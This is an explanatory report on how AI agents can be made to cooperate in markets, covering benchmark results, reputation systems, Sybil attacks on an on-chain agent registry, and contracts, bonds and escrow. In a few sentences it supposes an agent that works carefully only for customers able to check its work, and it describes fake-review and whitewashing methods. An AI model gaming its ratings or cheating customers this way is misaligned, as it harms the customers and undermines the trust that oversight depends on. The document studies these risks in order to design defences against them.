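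Whether a mediator removes the incentive to defect depends on its rule. One mediator in CoopEval's sample prompts cooperates on an agent's behalf even when the other agent has not delegated. The other agent can then defect and receive a payoff of 3.

### Contracts

Under a contract, the two sides agree in advance that an agent that defects alone will pay the other an amount t.

| | Translation agent works carefully | Works carelessly |
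|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent pays** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **Withholds payment** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If the other side cooperates, an agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If the other side defects, it gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases when t is more than 1. With a transfer of 1.5, for example, a lone defector gets 1.5 instead of 3. Both sides gain by signing, since they get 2 each with the contract and 1 each without it.

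Contracts require less of the agents than the other rules do, because an agent that has signed doesn't need to remember, trust or predict its counterpart. Someone does have to be able to collect the agreed transfer.

### How six models did under each rule

Tewolde and colleagues prove that these rules can work in many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. If every player strictly prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the game, each of the four rules lets the players obtain the preferred payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium, where nobody relies on a threat they wouldn't want to carry out. For repetition and reputation, another round has to be likely enough, and reputation has to include the records of past partners. The theorem doesn't imply that players will reach the better equilibrium, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under every rule.

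To see what models do in practice, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, which they counted as six models. Earlier experiments had usually looked at one rule at a time. In a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes, for instance, models played a donation game only against copies of themselves. In CoopEval, models from four developers played each other in every combination, in four social dilemmas:

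- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the game in the translation example.
- **Public goods:** three players decide whether to contribute to a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the lower bidder receives the lower price plus 2, and the higher bidder receives the lower price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives the price down to 2.
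- **Trust game:** an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business, while the business decides whether to share the returns.

The researchers ran each combination three times and collected over 50,000 decisions. In the repeated games, agents saw the past three rounds and had an 80% chance of playing another round. For mediation and contracts, the agents proposed mediators or contracts, voted on them, and played under the winner. The researchers tested two kinds of reputation. One showed a partner's own recent dealings, and the other also showed the dealings of that partner's past partners.

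On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The paper reports the averages, and the figures for single games are its average payoffs rescaled to this scale.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
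| Reputation, own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts did best on average, but mainly because they still worked well in the public goods game, where repetition and mediation did much worse. In the trust game, repetition alone did better than contracts. Reputation got two thirds of the way to full cooperation in the trust game but almost nowhere in the traveller's dilemma.

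The agents were fairly good at designing the rules. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made joint delegation an equilibrium. The weaker models had more trouble using the rules. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best option but then chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable".

An agent can also lose out even when the group's average payoff is high. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 available from full cooperation. These figures varied a lot between runs. Still, a principal cares about its own agent's payoff, and Claude's principal would have been better off without a contract.

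### What happens when the best earners spread

Principals will tend to switch to agents that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology. Each model starts with a sixth of the population. At every step, the simulation multiplies a model's share by a factor that rises with its average payoff against the current population, then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. After 1,000 steps, the average scores had changed as follows:

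| Rule | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a rule, GPT-4o cooperates, the other models exploit it, and selection removes it. With a rule, models that defect or misuse the rule eventually earn less, and their share of the population shrinks. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen started as the second-best earner but finished second from last, because it had done well only while the population was mixed. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation, where each agent's payoff depends on a changing set of partners.

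This suggests that competition among principals could support cooperation instead of eroding it. But the simulation only changes the proportions of six fixed models. Real competition would also produce new models, perhaps trained to find weaknesses in the rule.

Group size may matter too. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), agents played without any of these rules and copied the strategies of successful agents. Large groups settled into mostly selfish behaviour in all three games tested, while groups of four did somewhat better in two of them. This agrees with the first row of the table, but it doesn't show whether rules that work for two or three players would work for dozens.

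### Why reputation did so badly

*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde) suggests "strategic legibility" as the explanation, meaning how easily an agent can see what a rule changes and use that to make a good decision. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the final choice to whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to read a history, judge what it implies about the partner, and decide how to respond. The models mentioned uncertainty about the other player in 58% of their explanations under reputation, far more than under any other rule. The fuller record, which in theory solves second-order free riding, produced even less cooperation.

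The models' behaviour fits this explanation. They were quick to punish, defecting 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they didn't reward good conduct, and cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. All except Gemini also defected in 50–100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so bad records built up from the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff under the simpler form of reputation fell from 1.54 to 1.32 when the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, a change that should have encouraged cooperation.

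Long records can reduce cooperation even between the same two agents. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of a model play up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. Longer histories lowered cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21% when it saw eighty. Replacing the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length restored much of the cooperation, so the decline came from the history's content. One defection provokes another, and both stay visible for many rounds. People also hold grudges, but their memories fade, which gives a damaged relationship some chance to recover.

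Tewolde suggests another cause: the agents had no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour. Zhu and colleagues' gossip system gives this idea some support. After each encounter, the agent on the receiving end posts a public message that reports and judges what its partner did. This increased cooperation, and the agents came to shun persistent defectors. Simple good-or-bad labels couldn't fully replace the messages. In theory, if only the two participants know what happened, universal defection is the only subgame perfect equilibrium. If everyone hears about it, cooperation is possible once the chance of another round is at least the cost of helping divided by the benefit to the other side. In the translation example, that threshold is 1/2, the same as for repetition.

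Reputation may therefore work better for AI agents than its CoopEval score implies. But agents relying on it would also see different and partly mistaken information, a condition the benchmark left out. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that well-known reputation rules can break down in this situation because agents disagree about who deserves punishment.

### What the experimenters supplied

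CoopEval's software ran every institution perfectly. Each mediator followed its published rule exactly, and no operator could favour one side. The software transferred the points that a contract required, so no agent could refuse or be unable to hand them over. The histories were accurate, and no agent could escape a bad one by returning under a new name. The experiment is therefore good evidence that current models can use institutions that already work and, to some extent, write their terms. It did not test how to provide a mediator that rival firms trust or how to collect from an unwilling debtor.

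The ranking of the four rules is less certain. Tewolde cautions that the benchmark compares particular implementations and that others could rank differently. No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison yet. Other models might also behave differently. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found markedly different levels of cooperation across model families, and even between variants of related models. The closest evidence from other mixed groups mostly concerns how easily cooperation fails. When *Cooperation Without Adaptation* put two different models in the same group, one partner that stopped contributing in the last round often made the whole group miss its target, unless the others had been contributing more than their share.

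Contracts, the most successful rule, also depended on everyone knowing who had defected. The importer can't tell a careless translation from a careful one without a Korean reader. If checks catch careless work only half the time, a transfer of 1.5 becomes an expected penalty of 0.75, which is less than the 1 point that cheating gains. The transfer would have to exceed 2 to deter cheating, and an honest translator would then lose more each time a check wrongly flagged their work.

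## Identity and reputation: when a bad record can be discarded

Reputation was the least effective rule in CoopEval, even though agents there had fixed names and accurate records. An open market for agents may not guarantee either. If customers stop hiring a translation agent because it cheated them, its operator can register the same agent under a new name the same day. Reputation can deter cheating in such a market only if the operator loses enough by giving up the old name.

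### Reputation among people

The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They shipped goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily have kept some of the proceeds. The economic historian Avner Greif studied letters found in a Cairo synagogue and argued that the traders kept their agents honest by sharing news of cheats and refusing to hire anyone who had cheated any of them. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute this account and argue that the traders also relied on courts.

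Online marketplaces replaced the letters with public ratings. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, report that eBay users worked hard to collect good comments and avoid bad ones. After a mix-up, one seller sent a buyer more than the purchase price and asked him not to leave a negative comment. Two early studies that Friedman and Resnick cite suggest that negative comments lowered selling prices for at least some products, while positive comments had no clear effect. But the ratings were incomplete, because users withheld negative feedback, apparently for fear of getting it in return, and eBay's founder had to urge them to post it.

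Reputation works in such markets if future partners hear about cheating, the cheat keeps the same name, and future trade is worth more than a single theft. A Maghribi trader could hardly change his identity, but an eBay seller needed only a new email address to open an account with no history.

### Whitewashing and Sybil attacks

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to gain sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and when that group banished her, she joined another.

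In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain votes, ratings or influence. The computer scientist John Douceur described the problem in 2002 and argued that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how much computing power each participant has and how well they can coordinate their checks.

Both attacks rely on new names being easy to get, but a defence against one may not stop the other. Suppose a marketplace gives new agents no valuable work until they have been registered for a year. An operator caught cheating then has to wait a year to get valuable work under a new name, unless it registered twenty spare names a year earlier. A person would find it tiring to keep up twenty separate careers, but an operator can run twenty copies of an agent, have them hire and praise one another, and switch to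 one with a clean record whenever it needs to.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an agent gains G by cheating, over and above what honest work would have earned it that period. Its operator then pays C for a new name, and the agent earns nothing for n periods while customers learn to trust it. If it would otherwise have earned y per period, honesty pays when

G ≤ C + y(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) = C + yδ(1 − δⁿ) / (1 − δ).

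Here δ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of income received a period later. The gain from cheating must not exceed the cost of a new identity plus the income lost while rebuilding trust.

For example, an agent that earns 10 per period and has a discount factor of 0.95 would lose income worth about 43 today if rebuilding trust took 5 periods, and about 175 if it took 50. The wait is ten times as long but the loss is only about four times as large, because distant income counts for less. Even an agent that could never recover would lose only 190. If new names are free, an agent that can steal goods worth 100 will therefore do so when rebuilding takes 5 periods, and stay honest when it takes 50.

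This calculation assumes that customers always notice the theft. If they notice only half the time, the expected loss over 50 periods falls to about 88, and stealing goods worth 100 becomes profitable. It also assumes that the operator has no spare identity ready. An operator with an established second name has an n close to zero, and its only remaining cost is whatever it spent to keep that name in good standing.

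### The price newcomers pay

Customers make whitewashing costly by distrusting newcomers, but an honest agent entering the market for the first time also goes 50 periods without income and loses the same 175. Friedman and Resnick describe another support group, for parents of premature babies, that discovered an impostor. Its members agreed to let a coordinator verify that they really were such parents, but the suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

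Friedman and Resnick use a repeated prisoner's dilemma to ask whether a better rule could avoid this loss. In each period, players meet in random pairs, and some players leave and newcomers replace them. Each player sees everything its partner has done under the partner's current name. Mutual cooperation gives both players 1, mutual defection gives both 0, and a player that defects alone gets 2 while its partner gets −1.

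If names are permanent, the players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous period. A player who cheats gains 1 now but gets −1 instead of 1 in the next period, a loss of 2. Cheating therefore brings no expected gain as long as the player has at least an even chance of still being in the game next period. If players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer and everyone will cooperate with it, so the rule no longer deters cheating.

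Cooperation can survive if newcomers cooperate with established players who defect against them. A newcomer gets −1 at first, and so does a cheat that returns under a new name. But the newcomer and the established player together earn 1, instead of the 2 they would have earned if both had cooperated.

Newcomers can be spared these dues if players distrust them only when an established player misbehaved in the previous period. However, a single malicious player or accidental defection then makes everyone distrust newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that when a small but steady share of players is malicious or makes mistakes, no equilibrium in a large population achieves substantially more cooperation than one with dues.

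Another option is an entry fee, which increases C so that the market can trust newcomers immediately. The money isn't wasted, because somebody receives it. But a fee high enough to deter a large firm could exclude a hobbyist whose agent would earn very little.

Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An authority checks who each person is and issues them one certificate per market, using encryption so that the certificate doesn't reveal their name. The holder can stay anonymous but can't escape a bad record by getting a new identifier in the same market. For AI agents, the authority would have to limit certificates by person or company, since an operator can copy an agent at will. It would also have to decide how to treat companies that set up subsidiaries.

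### When a good reputation makes theft more tempting

The honesty condition treats the gain from cheating as fixed. But customers entrust more business to an agent with a better reputation, so it can gain more by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem.

The paper describes an agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level, F, measures how well customers rate the agent, and the maturity, M, measures how much evidence supports the rating. An agent with perfect scores from three customers has a high level but a low maturity. Both increase demand, v, which is the volume of business customers entrust to the agent. In the paper's numerical examples, v = √(F × M), so an agent with a high level but zero maturity attracts no business.

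In each period, the agent has two options:

- **Honest work.** It earns a fee f on each unit of business and decides how much effort to make. Effort costs money but improves its later ratings.
- **A one-shot deviation.** It takes a share θ (theta) of the business entrusted to it, pays a cost κ (kappa) to re-enter the market, and starts again with a poor reputation.

Let V be the value of all the income an agent can expect from a given reputation, and let c be the cost of its effort. Without a bond, theft pays when

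θv − κ + δV(after restarting) > fv − c + δV(after honest work).

A better reputation increases both the immediate gain from theft and the future income that theft destroys. These two effects are easiest to compare when reputations change extremely slowly. An honest agent then earns about fv in every period, which is worth fv / (1 − δ) in total, while a thief takes θv once. Temptation therefore grows with reputation if θ is greater than f / (1 − δ).

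In the paper's baseline example, an agent can steal 70% of the business it handles, earns a fee of 6%, pays 0.05 to re-enter and restarts with F and M at 0.01. The table applies the formulas for very slow change to these numbers, with a discount factor of 0.9. The bond is 20% of the business handled, and tying up the money costs 3% of the bond per period.

| Agent's position | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing now |
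|---|---|---|
| Middling reputation (demand 0.3), no bond | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Perfect reputation (demand 1), no bond | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Middling reputation, with bond | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Perfect reputation, with bond | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Without a bond, the agent with the middling reputation stays honest, but the one with the perfect reputation steals, even though it loses nearly all its future business. A customer who picked the best-rated agent would therefore pick one that steals. With a discount factor of 0.95, honest work would be worth 1.20 to the agent with the perfect reputation, so it wouldn't steal. Withholding payments until the agent has delivered would also help, because it lowers θ.

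The bond makes honesty the better choice in both cases, but it also reduces an honest agent's income and therefore its incentive to invest in good work. In the model, a larger bond never increases an honest agent's effort and may reduce it. If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger bond can bring stealing closer to being worthwhile for an agent with a very good reputation, though in the slow-change case it doesn't make an honest agent steal. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens if the cost of the bond exceeds the fee.

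In the model, theft is generally profitable in more situations if the agent keeps its name afterward than if it has to start again under a new one. An agent that starts again loses its whole record, while one that keeps its name only has a bad rating added to a long history. A marketplace that averages an agent's ratings over its lifetime may therefore be too lenient on established agents.

These results are about an idealised agent whose customers always respond to its conduct in the same way. The model leaves out fake reviews and mistaken ratings, and Gatta and colleagues haven't yet tested it on data from real markets. It also assumes that the agent, or whoever controls it, weighs the theft against its future income, which a language model may not do.

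### ERC-8004: a public registry of agents

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) first published it as a draft in August, and the software went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. *AgentValve* (October 2026) still calls it a proposed standard.

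The design has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. The Reputation Registry stores ratings. The Validation Registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks, such as running the same job again.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working Validation Registry on any of them.

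| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
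| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the 173,473 registrations were therefore placeholders. Some came in large batches, and on Ethereum 1% of the owners held 58.5% of the registered agents. The number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are trading.

The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can open a new account and post the rating from there. To find such accounts, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's first funds came from and flagged reviewers who shared a source. This is only a rule of thumb, since two people can share a source without working together. Other patterns suggest automation, such as groups of reviewers that worked through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and labels. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

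The ratings are also easy to distort. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and its own summary function takes a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop that attack but not a slower one, in which an attacker adds perfect ratings to raise an average. Raising the average of n ratings from m to a target t takes n(t − m) / (100 − t) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 would need two to reach 90. The median rated agent on each blockchain needed one, at a cost of about five cents or less.

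Using the median instead of the average would make a single extreme rating harmless. An attacker would have to supply about half of the ratings to control the median, but that isn't hard when agents have between two and seven ratings on average.

The numbers also measure different things. Some reviewers scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100 under the same label, "review", while hundreds of entries on Base recorded revenue in dollars. The designers left the scale open so that the registry could store many kinds of information. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges that Sybil attacks remain possible and expects other services to emerge that assess the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

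There has been little money to steal so far. Among the agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70. That is still 259 times the cost of a fake rating, but the study doesn't show that manipulated scores have caused anyone to lose money. The findings are strong evidence that buyers shouldn't rely on these scores, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a market with much larger sums at stake.

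Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verified payment or task, making influence more expensive where more money is at stake, and limiting it per principal instead of per account. Proof of payment alone wouldn't be enough, since an operator can pay its own spare agents and get the money back. *AgentValve* proposes to limit the damage instead, by capping what a buyer can risk on a group of agents according to how much trust honest agents have extended to that group. Adding a thousand fake members that all vouch for one another doesn't raise the cap.

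### What genuine ratings leave out

Even honest reviews can mislead, because the agent may change after it earns them. Its operator can replace the weights or rewrite the instructions and keep the same name. Human firms also keep their names as their staff change, but a firm normally can't replace everyone overnight without its customers noticing. ERC-8004 lets the owner update an agent's file and sell the agent's identity, so a buyer can acquire a good record without earning it.

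A market in names can do some good. Friedman and Resnick mention work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which the chance to sell a name gives its owner a reason to behave well even on the last job, when nothing would otherwise deter cheating. Future customers, however, need to know that the name has changed hands.

A good record in one task may also be weak evidence of skill at another. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of choosing an agent to audit the security of a financial program that holds $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs, with a 92% success rate in automated tests. Another has completed only 50, at 88%, but has also done 30 security audits, which experts checked by hand, with an 85% success rate. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent, although the second agent's record is much better evidence for this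 job.

One proposal is to keep a separate record for each type of work, with checks by experts counting for more than automated ones. This is plausible, but those who proposed it haven't tested it in an experiment. Separate records would also make it harder for newcomers, who would have to start with no record in each type of work.

An agent might also behave well only when someone is rating it. It could learn to pass the standard tests without being good at the job, or recognise which customers can judge its work. The translation agent might work carefully for customers who read Korean and carelessly for everyone else. Both groups would rate it highly, because the second group can't tell that the work is careless. Chishti and colleagues suggest generating new tests as needed and assigning reviewers at random, which would make it harder for the agent to know when to be careful.

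One published version of ERC-8004 required an agent to authorise each customer who wanted to rate it, so the agent could have withheld permission from a customer it meant to cheat. The version that Xiong and colleagues studied prevents this by letting anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators rate it, but that also lets in fake reviewers.

### What an agent's name refers to

An identity scheme can identify an agent by its key, model, operator or principal. A key is a secret number that the agent's software uses to sign messages. The operator runs the agent and may also be its principal, as the translation firm is. But if the importer rents its purchasing agent from a software company, the software company is the operator and the importer is the principal.

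| What the scheme identifies | What a match shows | What may still have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Key | the same secret number signed both messages | the key's owner, the model and the instructions |
| Model | the same weights produced both answers | the instructions, the tools, the operator and the principal |
| Operator | the same party runs the agent | the model, the instructions and the principal |
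| Principal | the agent acts for the same person or firm | the operator and everything it runs |

ERC-8004 by itself identifies only an account and whoever holds its key. Gatta and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's identity in the protocol from its economic identity, the party that would bear the consequences. To identify the model, the operator has to name it in a file and prove that the named model is the one running.

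These identities suit different kinds of record. Skill depends mainly on the weights, the instructions and the tools, so a record of good translations should count for less after a major update. Cheating may be the operator's or the principal's decision, and then a record of it should follow them to every agent they use. A single score for both will either let a dishonest operator clear its record by changing its model, or make an honest one rebuild its record after every improvement.

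Internet standards bodies are working on parts of this problem. Three groups discussed agent identity at a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. One maintains OAuth, the standard that lets an app act for a user without knowing the user's password. Another works on identifying programs that run across several computer systems, and the third discussed tracing actions that agents take on someone's behalf. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), a consultant's account of the meeting, describes work still in progress.

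One difficulty they discussed is that existing identifiers don't clearly distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. If the importer's agent creates a second agent to negotiate shipping, the shipping company may need to know whether the second agent has permission to spend $500, but not necessarily which copy it is dealing with or who gave the permission. Conversely, Flanagan points out that knowing which software is making a request doesn't help much in deciding whether to allow it.

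Identifying the principal would be the surest protection against whitewashing, but it would expose people who have done nothing wrong. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If every service saw the same identifier, the services could combine their records and learn all of this. Using a separate anonymous certificate for each market would prevent that, but a cheat banned from one market could then enter the next with a clean record.

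An AI that pursues its own goals, with no principal behind it, would be harder to limit to one name because it would have no owner listed in a register of people or companies. It could still hold a key and build up a record, but customers would have to rely on its interest in future income and on any bond it had posted.

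## Contracts, sanctions and courts: what an agent can be made to lose

Losing customers' trust is a weak penalty for an agent that can return under a new name. A contract can do more, because it gives the victim a claim to the cheat's money. Contracts did best in the CoopEval benchmark, where a large enough transfer removed the reason to cheat, but the software collected that transfer automatically. In an open market, someone has to set a rule, notice that an agent has broken it, judge the complaint, and impose a sanction that leaves the wrongdoer worse off.

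Some cases of careless work drop out at each step from detection to payment. Suppose a translation firm saves $20 by doing careless work on a $60 job. Half of customers notice, and a quarter of those complain. A judge upholds 80% of the complaints, and half of the customers who win collect. The chance that the firm ever pays is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 5%, so the penalty has to exceed $400 before careless work costs the firm more than it saves.

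Even a penalty that large works only if it affects the agent's choice, directly or through a principal who can change what the agent does.

### Judges without police

Medieval merchants faced a similar problem at the fairs of Champagne, where they traded with strangers who would soon leave for another country. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled how private judges applying merchants' own law, the "law merchant", could have kept them honest without being able to arrest anyone or seize any goods. In the model, each trader meets a new partner every time:

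1. Before dealing, each trader can pay the judge a fee to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader who paid the fee and was then cheated can pay to bring a case.
4. The judge finds out what happened and awards damages if the complaint is valid.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. If it refuses, the judge records this, and other traders no longer deal honestly with it.

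The translation payoffs can illustrate why this works. Let the fee be 0.1, the cost of suing 0.3 and the damages 1.5, with an 80% chance of another job, which means four expected later jobs. Each trader has to find four things worthwhile:

- **Asking.** A trader who skips the fee can't sue, so the other side cheats and both end up with 1. Paying the fee leads to honest trade, worth 2 − 0.1 = 1.9.
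- **Dealing honestly.** Cheating gains 1 and costs 1.5 in damages.
- **Suing.** A case costs 0.3 and brings in 1.5.
- **Paying the damages.** Refusing saves 1.5 but lowers the trader's income from 1.9 to 1 on each later job, a total loss of 3.6.

The damages must therefore be at least as large as both the gain from cheating and the cost of suing, but no larger than the value of staying in good standing. If the chance of another job falls to 50%, good standing is worth only 0.9, and no amount of damages can satisfy both limits.

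This arrangement avoids two problems with reputation. A trader doesn't have to interpret a stranger's history, because the judge answers yes or no. Victims also have a reason to report cheats, since they receive the damages. The judge has to be honest too. In an extension of the model, a judge who could take bribes refuses them if the future fees from an honest practice are worth more.

The model shows that such a system could work, but not that the fairs used it. Edwards and Ogilvie, who also dispute the account of the Maghribi traders, argue that the fairs relied heavily on courts and officials of the counts of Champagne.

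Software could make some of these steps much faster and easier. An agent can query a list of unpaid judgments in milliseconds and file a complaint automatically. The last step is weak because an agent can escape an unpaid judgment if it can discard its name. The most that a judge can then make it lose is the cost of a new name plus its income while it rebuilds trust. To collect more, the judge needs access to something that the agent or its principal can't abandon.

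### Making the principal pay

Hadfield and Koh describe a rule under which every agent that makes contracts has a registered person or firm who is responsible for everything it does, and who still owes its debts if the agent is deleted. The best argument for this rule is that the agent doesn't have to care about money, because the responsible person or firm chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides how much to spend on testing.

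The main objection is that the principal may be unable to prevent the harm. Principals control human employees and other representatives through pay, monitoring and the threat of punishment. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that these methods may fail with AI agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and which act at great speed and scale. Existing law also leaves gaps. Hadfield and Koh point out that a principal is normally liable only for acts within the authority it gave its agent or appeared to give it. If the translation agent starts selling insurance, its principal may not have to honour the policies.

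A rule with no such exceptions would protect victims better, but it could expose a small firm to losses far larger than its assets. Insurance might help, and some payment companies already offer similar protection. For example, American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. Registered agents are easier to trace, which presumably makes the promise less risky.

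*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system that holds owners responsible for their agents. Agents write the rules for shared projects, software carries them out, and humans judge misconduct and penalise the offending agent's owner. Only humans can change the basic rules. Ruan and Zhang expect that if each agent serves its owner's wishes and most owners are reasonable, the whole group will behave acceptably. That doesn't quite follow, since the agents in a price-fixing cartel could all be serving ordinary owners who want more profit.

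### Money locked up in advance

Bonds and escrow set money aside before anything goes wrong, so nobody has to find the wrongdoer's assets afterward. With a bond, the agent or its principal puts up money and forfeits it for proven misconduct. With escrow, a third party holds the customer's payment until someone approves the work. Both can work without a court, even between strangers who will never deal with each other again. But the money deters misconduct only if the agent or its owner values it.

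Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard for automated escrow on a blockchain. A smart contract, which is a program that moves money when certain conditions hold, takes the place of the third party. In the translation example, it would work as follows:

1. The importer's agent creates a job with a description, a deadline and the name of an evaluator who will judge the work. It can choose the translation agent now or later.
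2. The two sides agree on $60, and the importer's agent pays that amount into the smart contract. It can no longer take the money back on its own.
3. The translation agent submits a reference to its work, such as a fingerprint of the file. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The translation itself travels separately.
4. If the evaluator approves, the smart contract pays the translation agent, less any fees. If the evaluator rejects, the smart contract refunds the importer.
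5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund.

This prevents the importer from withholding payment after receiving good work, if the evaluator is honest. But the standard lets the importer name itself as evaluator, in which case it can keep both the translation and the money. An independent evaluator can cause the same loss by failing to act, since the importer is refunded at the deadline even if the translation agent has delivered.

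The sample code published with the draft pays the evaluator's fee only when the evaluator approves, which rewards leniency. An administrator can also replace the code, or raise the fees to as much as 100% of a payment that is still locked up. A marketplace could remove these powers, but the sample shows that an automated system can still require a lot of trust. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes, and that the standard provides "No dispute resolution or arbitration".

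### Why code cannot judge a translation

*Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (Fisher and McCormack, 2026) explains why the program needs an evaluator. Every computer that runs a blockchain must get the same result from the same input. A smart contract can therefore check whether a file with a given fingerprint arrived before Friday, but not whether a translation is "reasonable" or the firm made its "best efforts", because those questions depend on context and judgment. Fisher and McCormack note that Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract" in 1994, included arbitrators in his design for this reason.

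Some jobs have an exact test. If the job is to find the factors of a large number, a program can multiply them and release the payment if the product matches. A translation has no such test, so the evaluator has to decide outside the smart contract, which then carries out the decision.

Even the price can need interpretation. The text of ERC-8183 requires the importer's agent to state the price it expects when it pays, so that the payment fails if the price has changed. The sample code omits this check and lets the translation agent set the price, so that agent could raise it from $60 to $600 just before payment. The program would take $600 if the importer's account had authorised a withdrawal that large. A court would ask what the two sides had agreed. Allen et al. list interpreting code and deciding which country's law applies among the difficulties of settling disputes over smart contracts.

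Developers have begun to use AI models as evaluators. In one test reported on the forum thread *ERC-8183*, Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek examined the same work. Two approved it and one found the evidence insufficient, so the evaluator rejected the job. A translation agent in that position would lose its $60 on a split vote, with no appeal. Another contributor to *ERC-8183* suggests making evaluators post bonds and assigning them partly at random, so that customers can't pick a friendly one. The bond has to exceed what an evaluator could gain from corruption. Somebody also has to decide whether the evaluator was corrupt, which raises the same problem of judgment again.

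### Giving agents assets of their own

If an agent has no principal, the law could hold the agent itself liable. Companies are a precedent, since they are also artificial and can own property, sue and be sued. Hadfield and Koh note that an AI agent with this status would need assets in its own name, under its control and within reach of a court.

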